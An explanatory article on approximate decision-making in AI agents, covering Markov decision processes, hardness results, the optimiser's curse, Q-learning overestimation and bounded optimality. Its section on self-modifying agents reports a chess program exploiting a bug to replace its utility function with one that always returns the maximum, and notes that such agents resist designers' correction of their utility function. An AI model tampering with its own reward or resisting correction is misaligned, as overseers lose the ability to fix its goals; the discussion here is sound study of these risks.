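# Guarantees and verification for approximate decision procedures in AI agents

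## Decision by expected utility, and why agents approximate it

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a delivery robot, a chess program, or a controller that steers one aircraft away from another. The standard account of how an agent should choose comes from economics. It assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is, and has the agent take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Outside toy problems, almost no agent computes this average exactly. Agents instead use approximate decision procedures, which choose actions by estimating expected utility or by following rules that replace those estimates. Anyone deciding whether to trust such an agent needs to know how far the procedure's results can be from the exact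 answer, and what evidence there is that the error stays acceptably small.

### Expected utility and the Markov decision process

Take a small problem from a survey of planning under uncertainty, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), *Decision-Theoretic Planning*. An office robot holds the user's mail and a cup of coffee and has time for one action. Delivering the mail always works and has a utility of 1. Delivering the coffee has a utility of 3 but works only three times in ten; otherwise nothing changes. The expected utilities are

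mail: 1.0 × 1 = 1.0
coffee: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.9

so the robot should deliver the mail. The rule looks at the average and nothing else. As Ortega, Braun and colleagues note in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015), two actions with the same expected utility count as equal even if one of them has a far wider spread of results. A rare disaster affects the choice only through the utility and the probability that someone has assigned to it.

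Most decisions come in sequences, and an early action changes what later ones can achieve. Such a problem is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states; a set of actions; transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s; a reward R(s), the utility gained from one step in state s; and a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies utility for each step of delay. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that helps predict the future. Discounting keeps the total utility finite when the process has no end. It also suits a machine that has probability 1 − γ of breaking down at each step, as Boutilier and colleagues point out.

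A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The value function V gives the expected total utility obtainable from each state, and Q gives the same for each state and action:

Q(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′), with the sum over all next states s′
V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over all actions a

The greedy policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates are exact, the greedy policy is optimal, so solving these equations solves the whole problem. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013) gives the same rule in terms of costs to minimise.

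Now let the robot work without end, with γ = 0.9. It earns 3 for every step on which the user is not waiting for coffee and 1 for every step on which no mail is waiting. No new requests arrive. Four states are enough:

| State | Reward per step | V |
|---|---|---|
| Mail and coffee both still to deliver, robot holds both | 0 | 28.70 |
| Only coffee still to deliver | 1 | 31.89 |
| Only mail still to deliver | 3 | 39.00 |
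| Nothing left to deliver | 4 | 40.00 |

The calculation starts with the bottom row. With nothing left to deliver, the robot earns 4 at every step, for a total of 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. With only mail left, it earns 3 now and then moves to the bottom row, which gives 3 + 0.9 × 40 = 39. With only coffee left, a failed attempt leaves the robot where it was, so the unknown value v appears on both sides of the equation: v = 1 + 0.9 × (0.3 × 40 + 0.7v), which gives 31.89. In the top row, delivering the mail first has a Q of 0.9 × 31.89 = 28.70, and trying the coffee first has a Q of 0.9 × (0.3 × 39 + 0.7 × 28.70) = 28.61. Delivering the mail first is again better, but only by 0.09 in almost 29, so an estimate with an error of a third of one per cent could reverse the choice.

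### Why exact computation fails

A problem this small is easy to solve exactly. Value iteration starts from any guess at V and repeatedly applies the two equations to every state until the values settle. Each sweep takes on the order of |S|²|A| operations, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions, so the work per sweep grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In theory, then, exact solution is feasible when the process is known and fully observed.

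The obstacle is the size of the table. Boutilier and colleagues' full version of the office robot has five locations, five degrees of tidiness in the laboratory and four yes-or-no facts about mail and coffee, which makes 400 states. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles that number, so thirty more, a modest description of a real office, bring it to about 430 billion. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, makes the same point about what an agent has to store, since fifty independent propositions define more than a quadrillion possible worlds.

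A long horizon also requires more computation. Each sweep of value iteration shrinks the largest remaining error by the factor γ, so ten sweeps leave about 35 per cent of the error when γ is 0.9 and 99 per cent when γ is 0.999. An agent can avoid computing the full table by searching forward only from its present state, but the number of possible futures then grows exponentially with the depth of the search. With four actions and two possible results for each, ten steps of lookahead produce more than a billion branches.

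Settling for a nearly optimal policy does not, in general, remove the difficulty. In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) studied agents that see only an observation, such as a sensor reading, and must act without knowing the state. For policies that map each observation to one action, they proved that a polynomial-time algorithm could always find one worth at least some fixed fraction of the best only if P = NP. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

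Their proof turns 3SAT into a planning problem. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause. In the planning problem, the agent walks through the formula. At each step it sees only the name of a variable and declares that variable true or false. It must give the same answer whenever the same name comes up, so a policy is an assignment. The agent receives a large reward at the end if its answers satisfy every clause, and a reward of 1 otherwise. Suppose the large reward is 200 and a fast planner guarantees only 1 per cent of the best achievable value. If a satisfying assignment exists, the planner must return a policy worth at least 2, and every policy worth more than 1 is a satisfying assignment. Even this weak guarantee would therefore give a fast method for 3SAT.

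By a similar argument, Lusena and colleagues showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy that even matches the average of all such policies unless P = NP. If the policy may use the whole history of observations, approximating the best achievable value in polynomial time would require P = PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Even with full observation, finding a nearly optimal policy is EXP-hard when the problem is given as a compact list of features instead of a table of states, so it takes more than polynomial time whether or not P = NP.

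Inference is hard too, even before planning starts. An agent that cannot see the state has to infer the probability of each possible state from what it observes, often with a Bayesian network, which is a graph of random variables in which each variable's probabilities depend directly only on its parents. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard (at least as hard as 3SAT), as Huggins recounts in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013). Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that approximate inference is also NP-hard when the network may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. But if the ratio between the highest and lowest conditional probability of every value of every variable is moderate, their randomised algorithm approximates the answer in polynomial time. Huggins explains that near-certain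 probabilities make inference hard because they act like true and false in logic, so a network that contains them can encode 3SAT.

These worst-case results all rule out an algorithm that is fast and close to optimal on every problem, but a given method may still do well on the problems an agent actually meets. Lusena and colleagues make this point and conclude that testing may be the most appropriate way to check an approximation in reasonable time. A developer who claims a quality guarantee for a fast, general planner should therefore explain what special structure makes the guarantee possible.

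### What agents compute instead

Four substitutes are common, and each replaces a different part of the equations for Q and V.

A learned value function replaces V(s′) with an estimate. Instead of storing a value for every state in a table, the designer trains a parameterized function, now usually a neural network, on a sample of states and relies on it for the rest. The agent then acts greedily on the estimates. Training does not ensure that they are accurate in states unlike those in the sample.

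In limited search, the agent works out the next few steps and puts zero, or a rough estimate, in place of everything beyond them. This can go wrong because the agent's choice can depend on how far it looks ahead, even when the world is the same. Suppose the office robot starts empty-handed, with mail and coffee both to fetch, and adds up rewards without discounting. Looking two steps ahead, it goes for the mail, which has an expected total of 1 against 0.9 for the coffee. Looking three steps ahead, it goes for the coffee, which has 2.43 against 2.0 for the mail, because there is now time for a second attempt at delivery.

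With sampling, the agent replaces the probability-weighted sum with an average over simulated outcomes. In the earlier single choice between mail (1.0) and coffee (0.9), suppose the robot estimates the coffee's expected utility from ten simulated deliveries. About 35 per cent of the time, four or more succeed, which raises the estimate to at least 1.2, and the robot wrongly chooses coffee even though its simulator is perfect. With a thousand simulations, the chance of a wrong choice falls to about 1 per cent. Monte Carlo tree search combines sampling with limited search by growing a tree of possible futures through repeated simulation.

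A fixed heuristic replaces the maximisation itself. The rule "deliver mail before coffee", for example, requires no estimates. Another example is tallying, which counts the considerations for and against an option and weights them equally. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, cite studies in which tallying worked well in many settings, including on new problems. A fixed heuristic is right as long as the conditions that made it right persist. If the robot's coffee deliveries became reliable, the mail-first rule would start to reduce the agent's utility, and the agent would have no estimate that reflected the change.

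Approximation can still be rational, because the principle of maximising expected utility concerns which action the agent takes and leaves open how the agent arrives at it, as *Bounded Rationality* stresses. Horvitz (2013) argued in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* that under time pressure a rough method can have a higher expected value than a complete analysis, because the delay from analysing completely may reduce utility more than the rough method's error would. This idea ultimately leads to bounded optimality, where the goal is to find the best program a given machine can run.

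### Where the errors come from

An agent can choose badly because its utility function is wrong, because its world model (its description of how the environment responds to actions) is wrong, or because its computation is inexact. The choice between mail and coffee can go wrong in each of these ways. If the designer assigned mail a utility of 1 but the user values it at 0.5, the robot computes perfectly and delivers mail to someone who would rather have taken the chance of coffee. If coffee deliveries succeed half the time but the model puts the probability at 0.3, the robot still delivers mail, even though the true expected utility of coffee is 1.5. If the utilities and the model are both right, the robot can still wrongly choose coffee because its ten simulations happen to overestimate the chance of success.

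More computing power fixes only the last of these. If the utility function or world model is wrong, it can make matters worse, because the agent pursues the wrong target more efficiently. Horvitz observed that the axioms of probability and utility do not help with building the model, such as choosing which propositions to include and in how much detail. Most guarantees for approximate decision procedures therefore take the utility function and world model as given and limit the error of the computation. In practice, modeling and computational errors can be hard to separate. A value function learned from experience reflects both gaps in that experience and fitting errors, and an inspector may not be able to tell which caused a bad estimate.

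### Kinds of evidence

Horvitz reserved the word "approximation" for methods with a well-defined margin of error and used "heuristic" for methods whose performance is uncertain. He added that a heuristic can become an approximation after further study. The evidence from such study may vary considerably in strength.

A proof shows that a statement, such as "the robot never enters a room marked as closed", holds in every case the world model allows, including cases no tester would think to try. It does not cover anything the model leaves out.

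A bound is also a proved statement. It limits how much utility a policy can lose compared with the best one, and its usefulness depends on how small that limit is. In the robot's top state, the best policy is worth 28.70 and no reward is negative, so no policy can lose more than 28.70. A guarantee that the loss stays below 50 would therefore be true of every policy, including one that does nothing.

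A statistical estimate of an agent's failure rate comes from running the agent many times and counting the failures. The estimate has a margin of uncertainty, and it requires no access to the agent's internal workings. It applies to conditions like those of the trials, and very rare failures may not occur in any trial.

Finally, a tester or a program may search for situations in which the agent misbehaves and find none. This result doesn't estimate how often the agent fails or rule out any failure. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the search would have found a fault if one existed, so an assessor should ask what faults the same search has found in other agents.

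## How errors in estimated utility lead to unexpected actions

An agent that acts on estimates of utility will sometimes do things that neither its designer nor its testers expected, even when almost every estimate is nearly right. This can happen in several ways, and extra computing power helps with some much more than others.

### Near-ties

Suppose the office robot can fetch coffee by the corridor, with an expected utility of 10.0, or through the laboratory, with an expected utility of 9.9. If it underestimates the corridor by 0.1 and overestimates the laboratory by 0.1, these small errors reverse the ranking and the robot goes through the laboratory. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the robot picks the laboratory about 24 per cent of the time.

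The mistake lowers utility by 0.1. If every estimate is within 0.1 of the true utility, the chosen route is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. But that limit covers only what the utility function counts. On the chosen route, the robot passes different people and equipment in the laboratory than it would on the best route, and if the designer gave broken glassware no weight, the 0.1 loss does not include any glassware the robot breaks. Proving that an agent loses little utility therefore does not prove that it behaves much like an agent that computes exactly.

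Errors in estimated utility can change which action an agent chooses only if they differ between actions. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) observe in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that raising every value by the same amount leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. In a learned value function, the differences in error stay fixed once training ends, so a robot that chooses between the same two routes every day always takes the same one. If the designer retrains it on fresh data, the new version may be just as accurate on average but always take the other route, in which case tests of the old version are poor evidence about the new one.

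More computation shrinks the errors, which makes near-ties rarer but cannot eliminate them. Estimates accurate to within 0.001 can still rank a route worth 9.9995 above one worth 10.0000. A designer who cares which route the robot takes has to include the reason in the utility function or a specification.

### The optimiser's curse

The highest of an agent's utility estimates tends to be too high, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average. This happens because an action can rank first when its utility is overestimated, not only when its utility is high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and measured it by the expected disappointment, the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value.

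Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures for up to ten equally good options whose errors are independent and normal. The chance that all n estimates lie below some value is the chance for a single estimate, raised to the power n. The same formula extends the figures to longer lists:

| Equally good actions | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
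|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The effect doesn't depend on the normal distribution. Ben-Haim gives a short proof that assumes only unbiased estimates. If A is the chosen action and B is the truly best one, A's estimate is at least as high as B's, since the agent chose A, and A's true value is at most B's. So A's error, its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. Which action is truly best doesn't depend on the errors, so B's error averages zero, and A's must average zero or more.

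Differences between the options' true values weaken the curse, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced figures that a simulation fault had made too low. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported, and the agent finds the best option 73 per cent of the time. With gaps of 0.2 standard deviations, it does so only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a random guess. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because an error that raises every estimate equally gives no option an advantage.

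If the actions are equally good, the agent gets less than it expected but loses nothing by its choice. It can lose when it knows some values more accurately than others. Suppose the robot knows that its usual route is worth exactly 0.5. It also has ten untried routes, each actually worth 0, and its estimates of these have errors with a standard deviation of 1. More than 97 per cent of the time, at least one untried route will look better than the usual one. Considering more options can also make a bad choice more likely. If the usual route is worth 2, the robot leaves it about 21 per cent of the time when there are ten untried routes, but almost always when there are a thousand.

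Whether extra computation helps depends on how the agent allocates it. If the agent divides 10,000 simulations equally among ten actions, it overestimates the utility of the action it chooses by an average of about 5 per cent of the standard deviation of a single simulated result. If it divides them among a thousand actions, the average overestimate is about one standard deviation.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of ten actions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation errors have the same spread. The highest estimate then averages 2.18, but the true value of that action averages only 1.09. Bayes' rule, which combines the estimate with the prior expectation, halves every estimate in this case and removes the bias exactly. When some estimates are noisier than others, it shrinks the noisy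 ones more, so it can also change which action is chosen.

Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the prior probabilities. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes Smith and Winkler's method as hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the prior from the whole group of options. This only partly answers the objection, because an option unlike the rest of the group may get the wrong correction.

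### Overestimation in Q-learning

In a single decision the curse spoils one estimate. Q-learning, a standard method for learning Q from experience without a world model, builds it into the training. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then moves its estimate of Q(s,a) part of the way towards a target:

target = r + γ × the largest estimated Q(s′,a′) over all actions a′

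The largest estimate is too high on average, so the target is too high as well. *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging* (2024) derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least the maximum of the averages. The inflated value of s′ then feeds into the value of s, and from there into the values of the states that lead to s.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) describes a roulette experiment in which an agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away for a payoff of $0. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average, so walking away is best. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent acting greedily on them would keep gambling. Each estimate was a plain average of all its past targets, so the inflated early targets lost influence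 slowly. When recent targets were given more weight, the estimates were still about $9.60.

Van Hasselt's alternative, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates learned from separate experience. It uses one set to choose the action in s′ and the other to estimate that action's value. An overestimate in the first set can still determine which action is chosen, but the second set is unlikely to contain the same error. In the roulette experiment, double Q-learning's estimates approached the true values much faster.

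The double method can underestimate value, because the action it selects is sometimes not the best one. Take two actions with true values 1 and 0, and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The larger estimate averages 1.20, too high by 0.20. Under the double method, the agent selects the wrong action 24 per cent of the time, so the value it records averages 0.76, too low by 0.24. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) reports experiments in which replacing overestimation with underestimation was not always desirable. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) reports that, with approximation errors, double Q-learning can have several approximate fixed points, some of which are not optimal.

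Overestimation occurs in deterministic games as well as in games of chance like roulette. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver studied DQN, a deep neural network that learned by Q-learning to play deterministic Atari video games. They compared the network's value estimates with the discounted scores that the finished policy actually collected, and found overestimation in all 49 games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose, which is good evidence that overestimation was harming the policy.

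Double DQN changed only the learning target, so that one copy of the network chose the action and an older copy estimated its value. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5 to 114.7. Asterix rose from 70 to 180, but Centipede fell from 63 to 21, and the original DQN had already played Pong optimally despite its inflated values. The correction helps overall but guarantees nothing about a particular task. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in reinforcement learning for control.

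Both methods converge to the correct values if they store the values in a small table and keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, so longer training eventually corrects the errors in that case. The proof of this doesn't extend to neural networks, which have to estimate the values of states they never encountered in training.

### States where nobody checked the estimate

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver show that estimating values between sampled states can cause overestimation even without noise. They fitted polynomial curves to the true values of ten actions at a few sampled states. Less flexible curves missed some of the sampled points. More flexible curves passed through all of them, so they would look better to an inspector who checked only those points. But they were less accurate between the points, and the highest of the ten curves overestimated the true value by more.

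An agent that acts on its estimates makes this worse, because it seeks out the states that look best, and a state may look best only because its estimate is much too high. Suppose the office robot can wait for orders in any of 1,000 places. In 990 of them, waiting is worth 10, and the estimates are within 0.1 of that. The other ten are in a wing the training data didn't cover. Waiting there is worth 6, and the errors have a standard deviation of 5. About nine times out of ten, at least one place in the unfamiliar wing has the highest estimate, so the robot goes there.

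A tester who checks fifty places at random has a 60 per cent chance of missing that wing entirely. The tester would then report that the estimates are accurate to within 0.1, which is true of the places tested but irrelevant to where the robot waits. A better check would sample the places that the finished policy chooses. The tester would have to repeat it after each retraining, since a new policy chooses new places.

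An agent that is still learning may correct an overestimate by taking the action, getting less than it expected and lowering the estimate. Some designers add a bonus to uncertain actions so that the agent explores them. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver distinguish this bonus from overestimation, which arises after the agent has updated its values and gives no sign that they are uncertain. An agent whose estimates are frozen keeps repeating the mistake. Extra computation on the same data doesn't help much either, because the agent needs experience of the action's results or a reliable model of them.

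### Outcomes too large to leave out

Every practical calculation omits some unlikely outcomes. This is safe only if those outcomes cannot change the expected utility much, and with unbounded utilities they can. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks an agent to give up 5 units of utility and promises 10¹⁵ units in return. The agent gives the stranger a one in 10¹² chance of being honest. The expected gain is 10¹⁵/10¹² = 1,000 units, so an exact maximiser accepts. If the agent assigns a lower probability, the stranger can promise more.

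An approximate agent that ignores every outcome less likely than one in a billion would refuse. By its own utilities and probabilities, its calculation is off by 1,000, even though refusing looks sensible. The outcomes it included may add up to 10. Moving the cut-off to one in a trillion would reverse the decision, so the agent's behaviour depends on a setting that its programmer probably chose for speed.

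In some settings, there is no exact expected utility for an agent to approximate. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent whose hypotheses about the world are computer programs. The agent gives every program that fits its observations a positive probability, no lower than some computable limit. De Blanc proves that a computable utility function then has well-defined expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

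De Blanc's proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. As n increases, the largest output that any of the first n programs produces from a given input repeatedly overtakes every computable function. De Blanc uses these programs to construct hypotheses that fit the observations and have utilities at least as large as those outputs. The probabilities of these hypotheses can shrink only as fast as a computable limit allows, so the sum for expected utility contains infinitely many terms of size 1 or more and does not converge.

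*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the argument to policies for agents that act and observe repeatedly. If utility depends on what the agent perceives and has no computable upper or lower bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent cannot use it to rank policies. More computation does not help, because the sum that defines expected utility does not converge.

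De Blanc lists several possible solutions, including a smaller set of hypotheses, but suggests that a bounded utility function may be the simplest. The agents that engineers build usually have one already. The office robot's total utility, for example, always lies between 0 and 40, so outcomes with a combined probability of one in a million can change an expected utility by at most 0.00004. But the bound must be fairly small to be useful. With an upper bound of 10¹⁵, omitting a one-in-a-billion outcome could still change the expected utility by a million.

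### Agents that can change themselves

An agent that can rewrite its own program also chooses how it will make later decisions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models this by having every action specify both what the agent does in the world and the policy it will use at the next step. Its example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum.

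The program's next action depends on how it values the future. If it scores future events with the utility function it will have at the time, the command is its best available move. If it uses its present utility function but ignores how the change would affect its later moves, it is indifferent to the command and may damage itself by accident. If it uses its present utility function and also predicts how the altered program would play, it does not run the command, because the altered program's utility would not depend on winning at chess.

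Everitt and colleagues proved that if an agent of this last kind starts with an exactly optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in the situations the agent actually reaches. However, such an agent will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function.

The theorem assumes perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, dropped that assumption. Their agent starts with a policy whose expected discounted utility is within a small amount δ of the best possible, and each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. They proved that the expected loss from step t onwards, valued as of step t, can be as large as

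the smaller of δ/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

where the second quantity is all the utility that is available. The reason is discounting. At the first step, a loss that begins at step t counts for only γ^(t−1) of its size, so a large loss far enough ahead fits within δ. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the limit grows as follows:

| Step | Largest possible loss from that step on, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
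| 20 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 5.01 |
| 67 | 10.00 |

Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to this limit. It can earn 1 or 0 at each step, and each of its policies specifies the next one as its successor. With the numbers above, the first 66 policies earn 1 and all later ones earn 0. The agent's loss is less than 0.01 when measured from the first step, even though it loses all the utility it could have earned from step 67 onwards.

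By contrast, if an agent optimises perfectly but has errors in its knowledge, the possible loss doesn't grow over time. For example, if its utility function is off by up to 0.01 per step and γ = 0.9, it can lose up to 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2 from any step onwards, which is twenty times the initial loss in the table. Tětek and colleagues proved similar fixed limits for wrong beliefs about the environment and for a discount factor that is too low. The original error stays the same size because a perfect optimiser never adopts a successor that is worse by its own standards.

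These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent decays like this. They assume the agent can change itself freely and no human can correct it. The loss also matters only to someone who cares about step 67 for its own sake. The decay is a real failure if the designer discounted the future only to make planning easier, but if discounting reflects what people want, the agent has lost only 0.01, which shouldn't concern anyone.

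The theorem also assumes only that the agent is nearly optimal at the start. An agent whose procedure stays within δ of the best in every situation it can reach cannot decay like this at any step. Self-modification is dangerous because the agent may replace the procedure that had this property. A guarantee for a self-modifying agent therefore has to cover every procedure it could adopt.

More computation delays the decay but doesn't prevent it unless the optimisation becomes exact. Cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 postpones the total loss in this example by about 44 steps.

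## Stating what an approximation must achieve

A guarantee is a claim that a procedure meets some standard, and the same procedure can meet one standard and fail another. A developer might promise that the procedure comes close to the best achievable utility, that it never breaks a stated constraint, that it does better than a trusted baseline, or that it is the best program the agent's hardware can run.

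### Four verdicts on one robot

Suppose the office robot now delivers parcels and earns more utility the sooner each one arrives. A policy that computed everything exactly and instantly would average 10 per delivery. The actual robot searches for a route for one second, sets off, and averages 9.6. About once in a thousand deliveries, it takes a shortcut through the laboratory while the laboratory is marked as closed. The robot's old program, which everyone in the office trusted, always used the corridor and averaged 9.0. Suppose the engineers also know that the best program for the robot's processor would average 9.7.

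| Standard | Planner | Planner with the closed laboratory blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 per cent of the best possible policy | Pass (9.6) | Fail (9.4) |
| Never enters the closed laboratory | Fail | Pass |
| Better on average than the old program | Pass | Pass |
| Best program for the processor | Fail | Fail |

Blocking the laboratory forces some detours, which lower the average to 9.4 and change two of the verdicts. The repaired planner fails the first test because it is compared with the best possible policy, which also crosses the closed laboratory. That policy does so because the utility function gives the closure no weight. If the best policy that respects the closure averages 9.8, the repaired planner is 4 per cent worse than that policy. Anyone claiming near-optimality therefore has to state which policies are used for comparison.

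Each standard also has its own weakness. The best possible value is usually unknown, although performance-loss bounds can cap the shortfall without computing it. A robot can satisfy the constraint without being useful, for example by never leaving its dock. It can also beat the baseline on average but do much worse on the few deliveries that matter most. If the processor were too slow to plan at all, the best program for it might be the old corridor rule. An assessor will often want a constraint to cover harms that the utility function leaves out, and one of the other standards to ensure that the agent is useful.

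### Whether theory has to come first

All these tests assume that someone can write down the problem the agent is supposed to solve. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues that nobody can do this yet for very capable agents, and that confidence in such agents depends on being able to do so.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that when mistakes could be catastrophic, even extensive testing is not enough. Their example is a genetic algorithm that Bird and Layzell described in 2002, which was supposed to produce an oscillator. It turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have revealed this solution. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that designers also need a precise statement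 of the problem and an explanation of why the practical system should solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the statement can begin earlier.

Their analogy is chess. A game tree contains every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. An ideal player could find the best move in any position by working backwards from the finished games. No computer can build the whole tree, but the tree defines what a practical program is approximating. A rule that counts the pieces on each side, for example, roughly estimates the value of one position in the tree. Without the idea of the full tree, it would be hard to justify confidence in the rule. That idea wasn't obvious. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon described the ideal solution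 in 1950.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that "good decisions" still have no such definition for an agent that is part of its own environment. The usual rule compares what would happen under each available action. But a deterministic program in a deterministic world takes exactly one action, and it is unclear what "would happen" means for the actions it doesn't take.

The prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, illustrates the difficulty. Both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. If it uses standard causal reasoning, it treats the copy's choice as fixed, so defecting always looks better and both players end up with 1. Yet the copy must make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 each and 1 each. If the opponent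 matches the agent's choice only 98 per cent of the time, the expected payoff, taking the match into account, is 2.94 for cooperating and 1.08 for defecting. Soares and Fallenstein point out that there is no satisfactory general rule for when to count such a match, for instance when the opponent runs the same algorithm in another programming language. The problem can arise in practice whenever others act on predictions of what the agent will do.

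Daniel Dewey, a program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, doubted that research of this kind would help with real systems. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reviews his objections alongside others. Dewey pointed to two existing ideal theories, Solomonoff induction and AIXI. Solomonoff induction predicts observations by considering every computer program that could have produced them and giving simpler programs more weight. AIXI extends this to an agent that acts. Both are close to what the research programme is looking for, but Dewey saw no sign that either had been applicable to real AI systems. He also thought a complete theory might require too much computation for any practical system to use.

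Other critics doubt that the theory exists. Rohin Shah expects theories of rationality to remain too imprecise to support further theory, and Paul Christiano expects the details of good reasoning to be messy. Richard Ngo argues that machine learning safety research can also make people less confused about agency. Wei Dai has warned that better theory could speed up the development of powerful AI more than it helps make AI safe, and gave this as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

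The replies vary with what each defender expects the theory to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky compares building safe advanced AI without this understanding to building a Moon rocket without calculus. Some critics complain that the theoretical problems seem remote from particular failures, and Nate Soares replies that he expects progress on them to help with many kinds of failure at once. Abram Demski expects that a theory will eventually let people build agents from the ground up. This would require a theory of at least one safe design, which is much less than a theory that predicts what any agent will do, however it was made. Demski could therefore be right even if a theory cannot explain today's neural networks, but his theory would help only if developers chose to build agents from the ground up.

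Rice and Manheim leave the dispute open and report wide agreement that several approaches are worth pursuing. The chess analogy is a good argument for stating the problem before trusting a heuristic. It is a weaker argument for solving the general problem of agency first, because many useful agents face narrower problems that designers can already state, as with the office robot's Markov decision process. The lack of a general solution matters more for an agent that other programs predict or that can rewrite itself.

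### The best program for a given machine

A designer can avoid comparing an agent with a calculation it could never finish by comparing it only with other programs that would run on the same machine. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, developed this idea in 1995. They write V(l, M, E) for the expected utility when machine M runs program l in an environment drawn from the set E. A program is bounded-optimal if

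V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run

The score is for the whole program, so it accounts for the effects of time spent computing. A chess program that always finds the right move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long. Choosing the best computation separately for each decision doesn't solve the problem, since that choice takes time too. At least one program always meets the definition, because a machine with a fixed memory can hold only finitely many programs. But knowing that such a program exists doesn't tell us how to find it, and Russell and Subramanian say they are not ready to announce the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer.

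They do show how to find the best program for a simple kind of agent. Their example is a machine that must read each letter's address and sort the letter before the next one arrives. The machine has several recognition rules, each with a run time and a quality, which is the expected utility of acting on its answer. A program is a list of rules to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the answer from the highest-quality rule it has finished.

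Take three rules from their paper, and suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds:

| Rule | Quality | Run time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2 seconds |
| B | 0.5 | 5 seconds |
| C | 0.7 | 7 seconds |

If the machine runs A and then B, it has A's answer from 2 to 7 seconds and B's answer from then on. The expected utility is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it runs C alone, the most accurate rule, it has an answer only in the last three seconds, and the expected utility is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. B alone also gives 0.25, and no other list does better, so A followed by B is one of the bounded-optimal programs.

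For longer lists of rules, Russell and Subramanian use dynamic programming, which builds the best list from the best shorter lists. This takes on the order of n²L operations for n rules with a total run time of L. In a simulated sorter with forty neural networks to choose from, the best sequence performed about 7 per cent better than the best single network at around six letters a minute, without extra computing power. The simulation assumed a smooth formula for how accuracy rises with run time, so the 7 per cent is an illustration, not a measurement of a real sorter.

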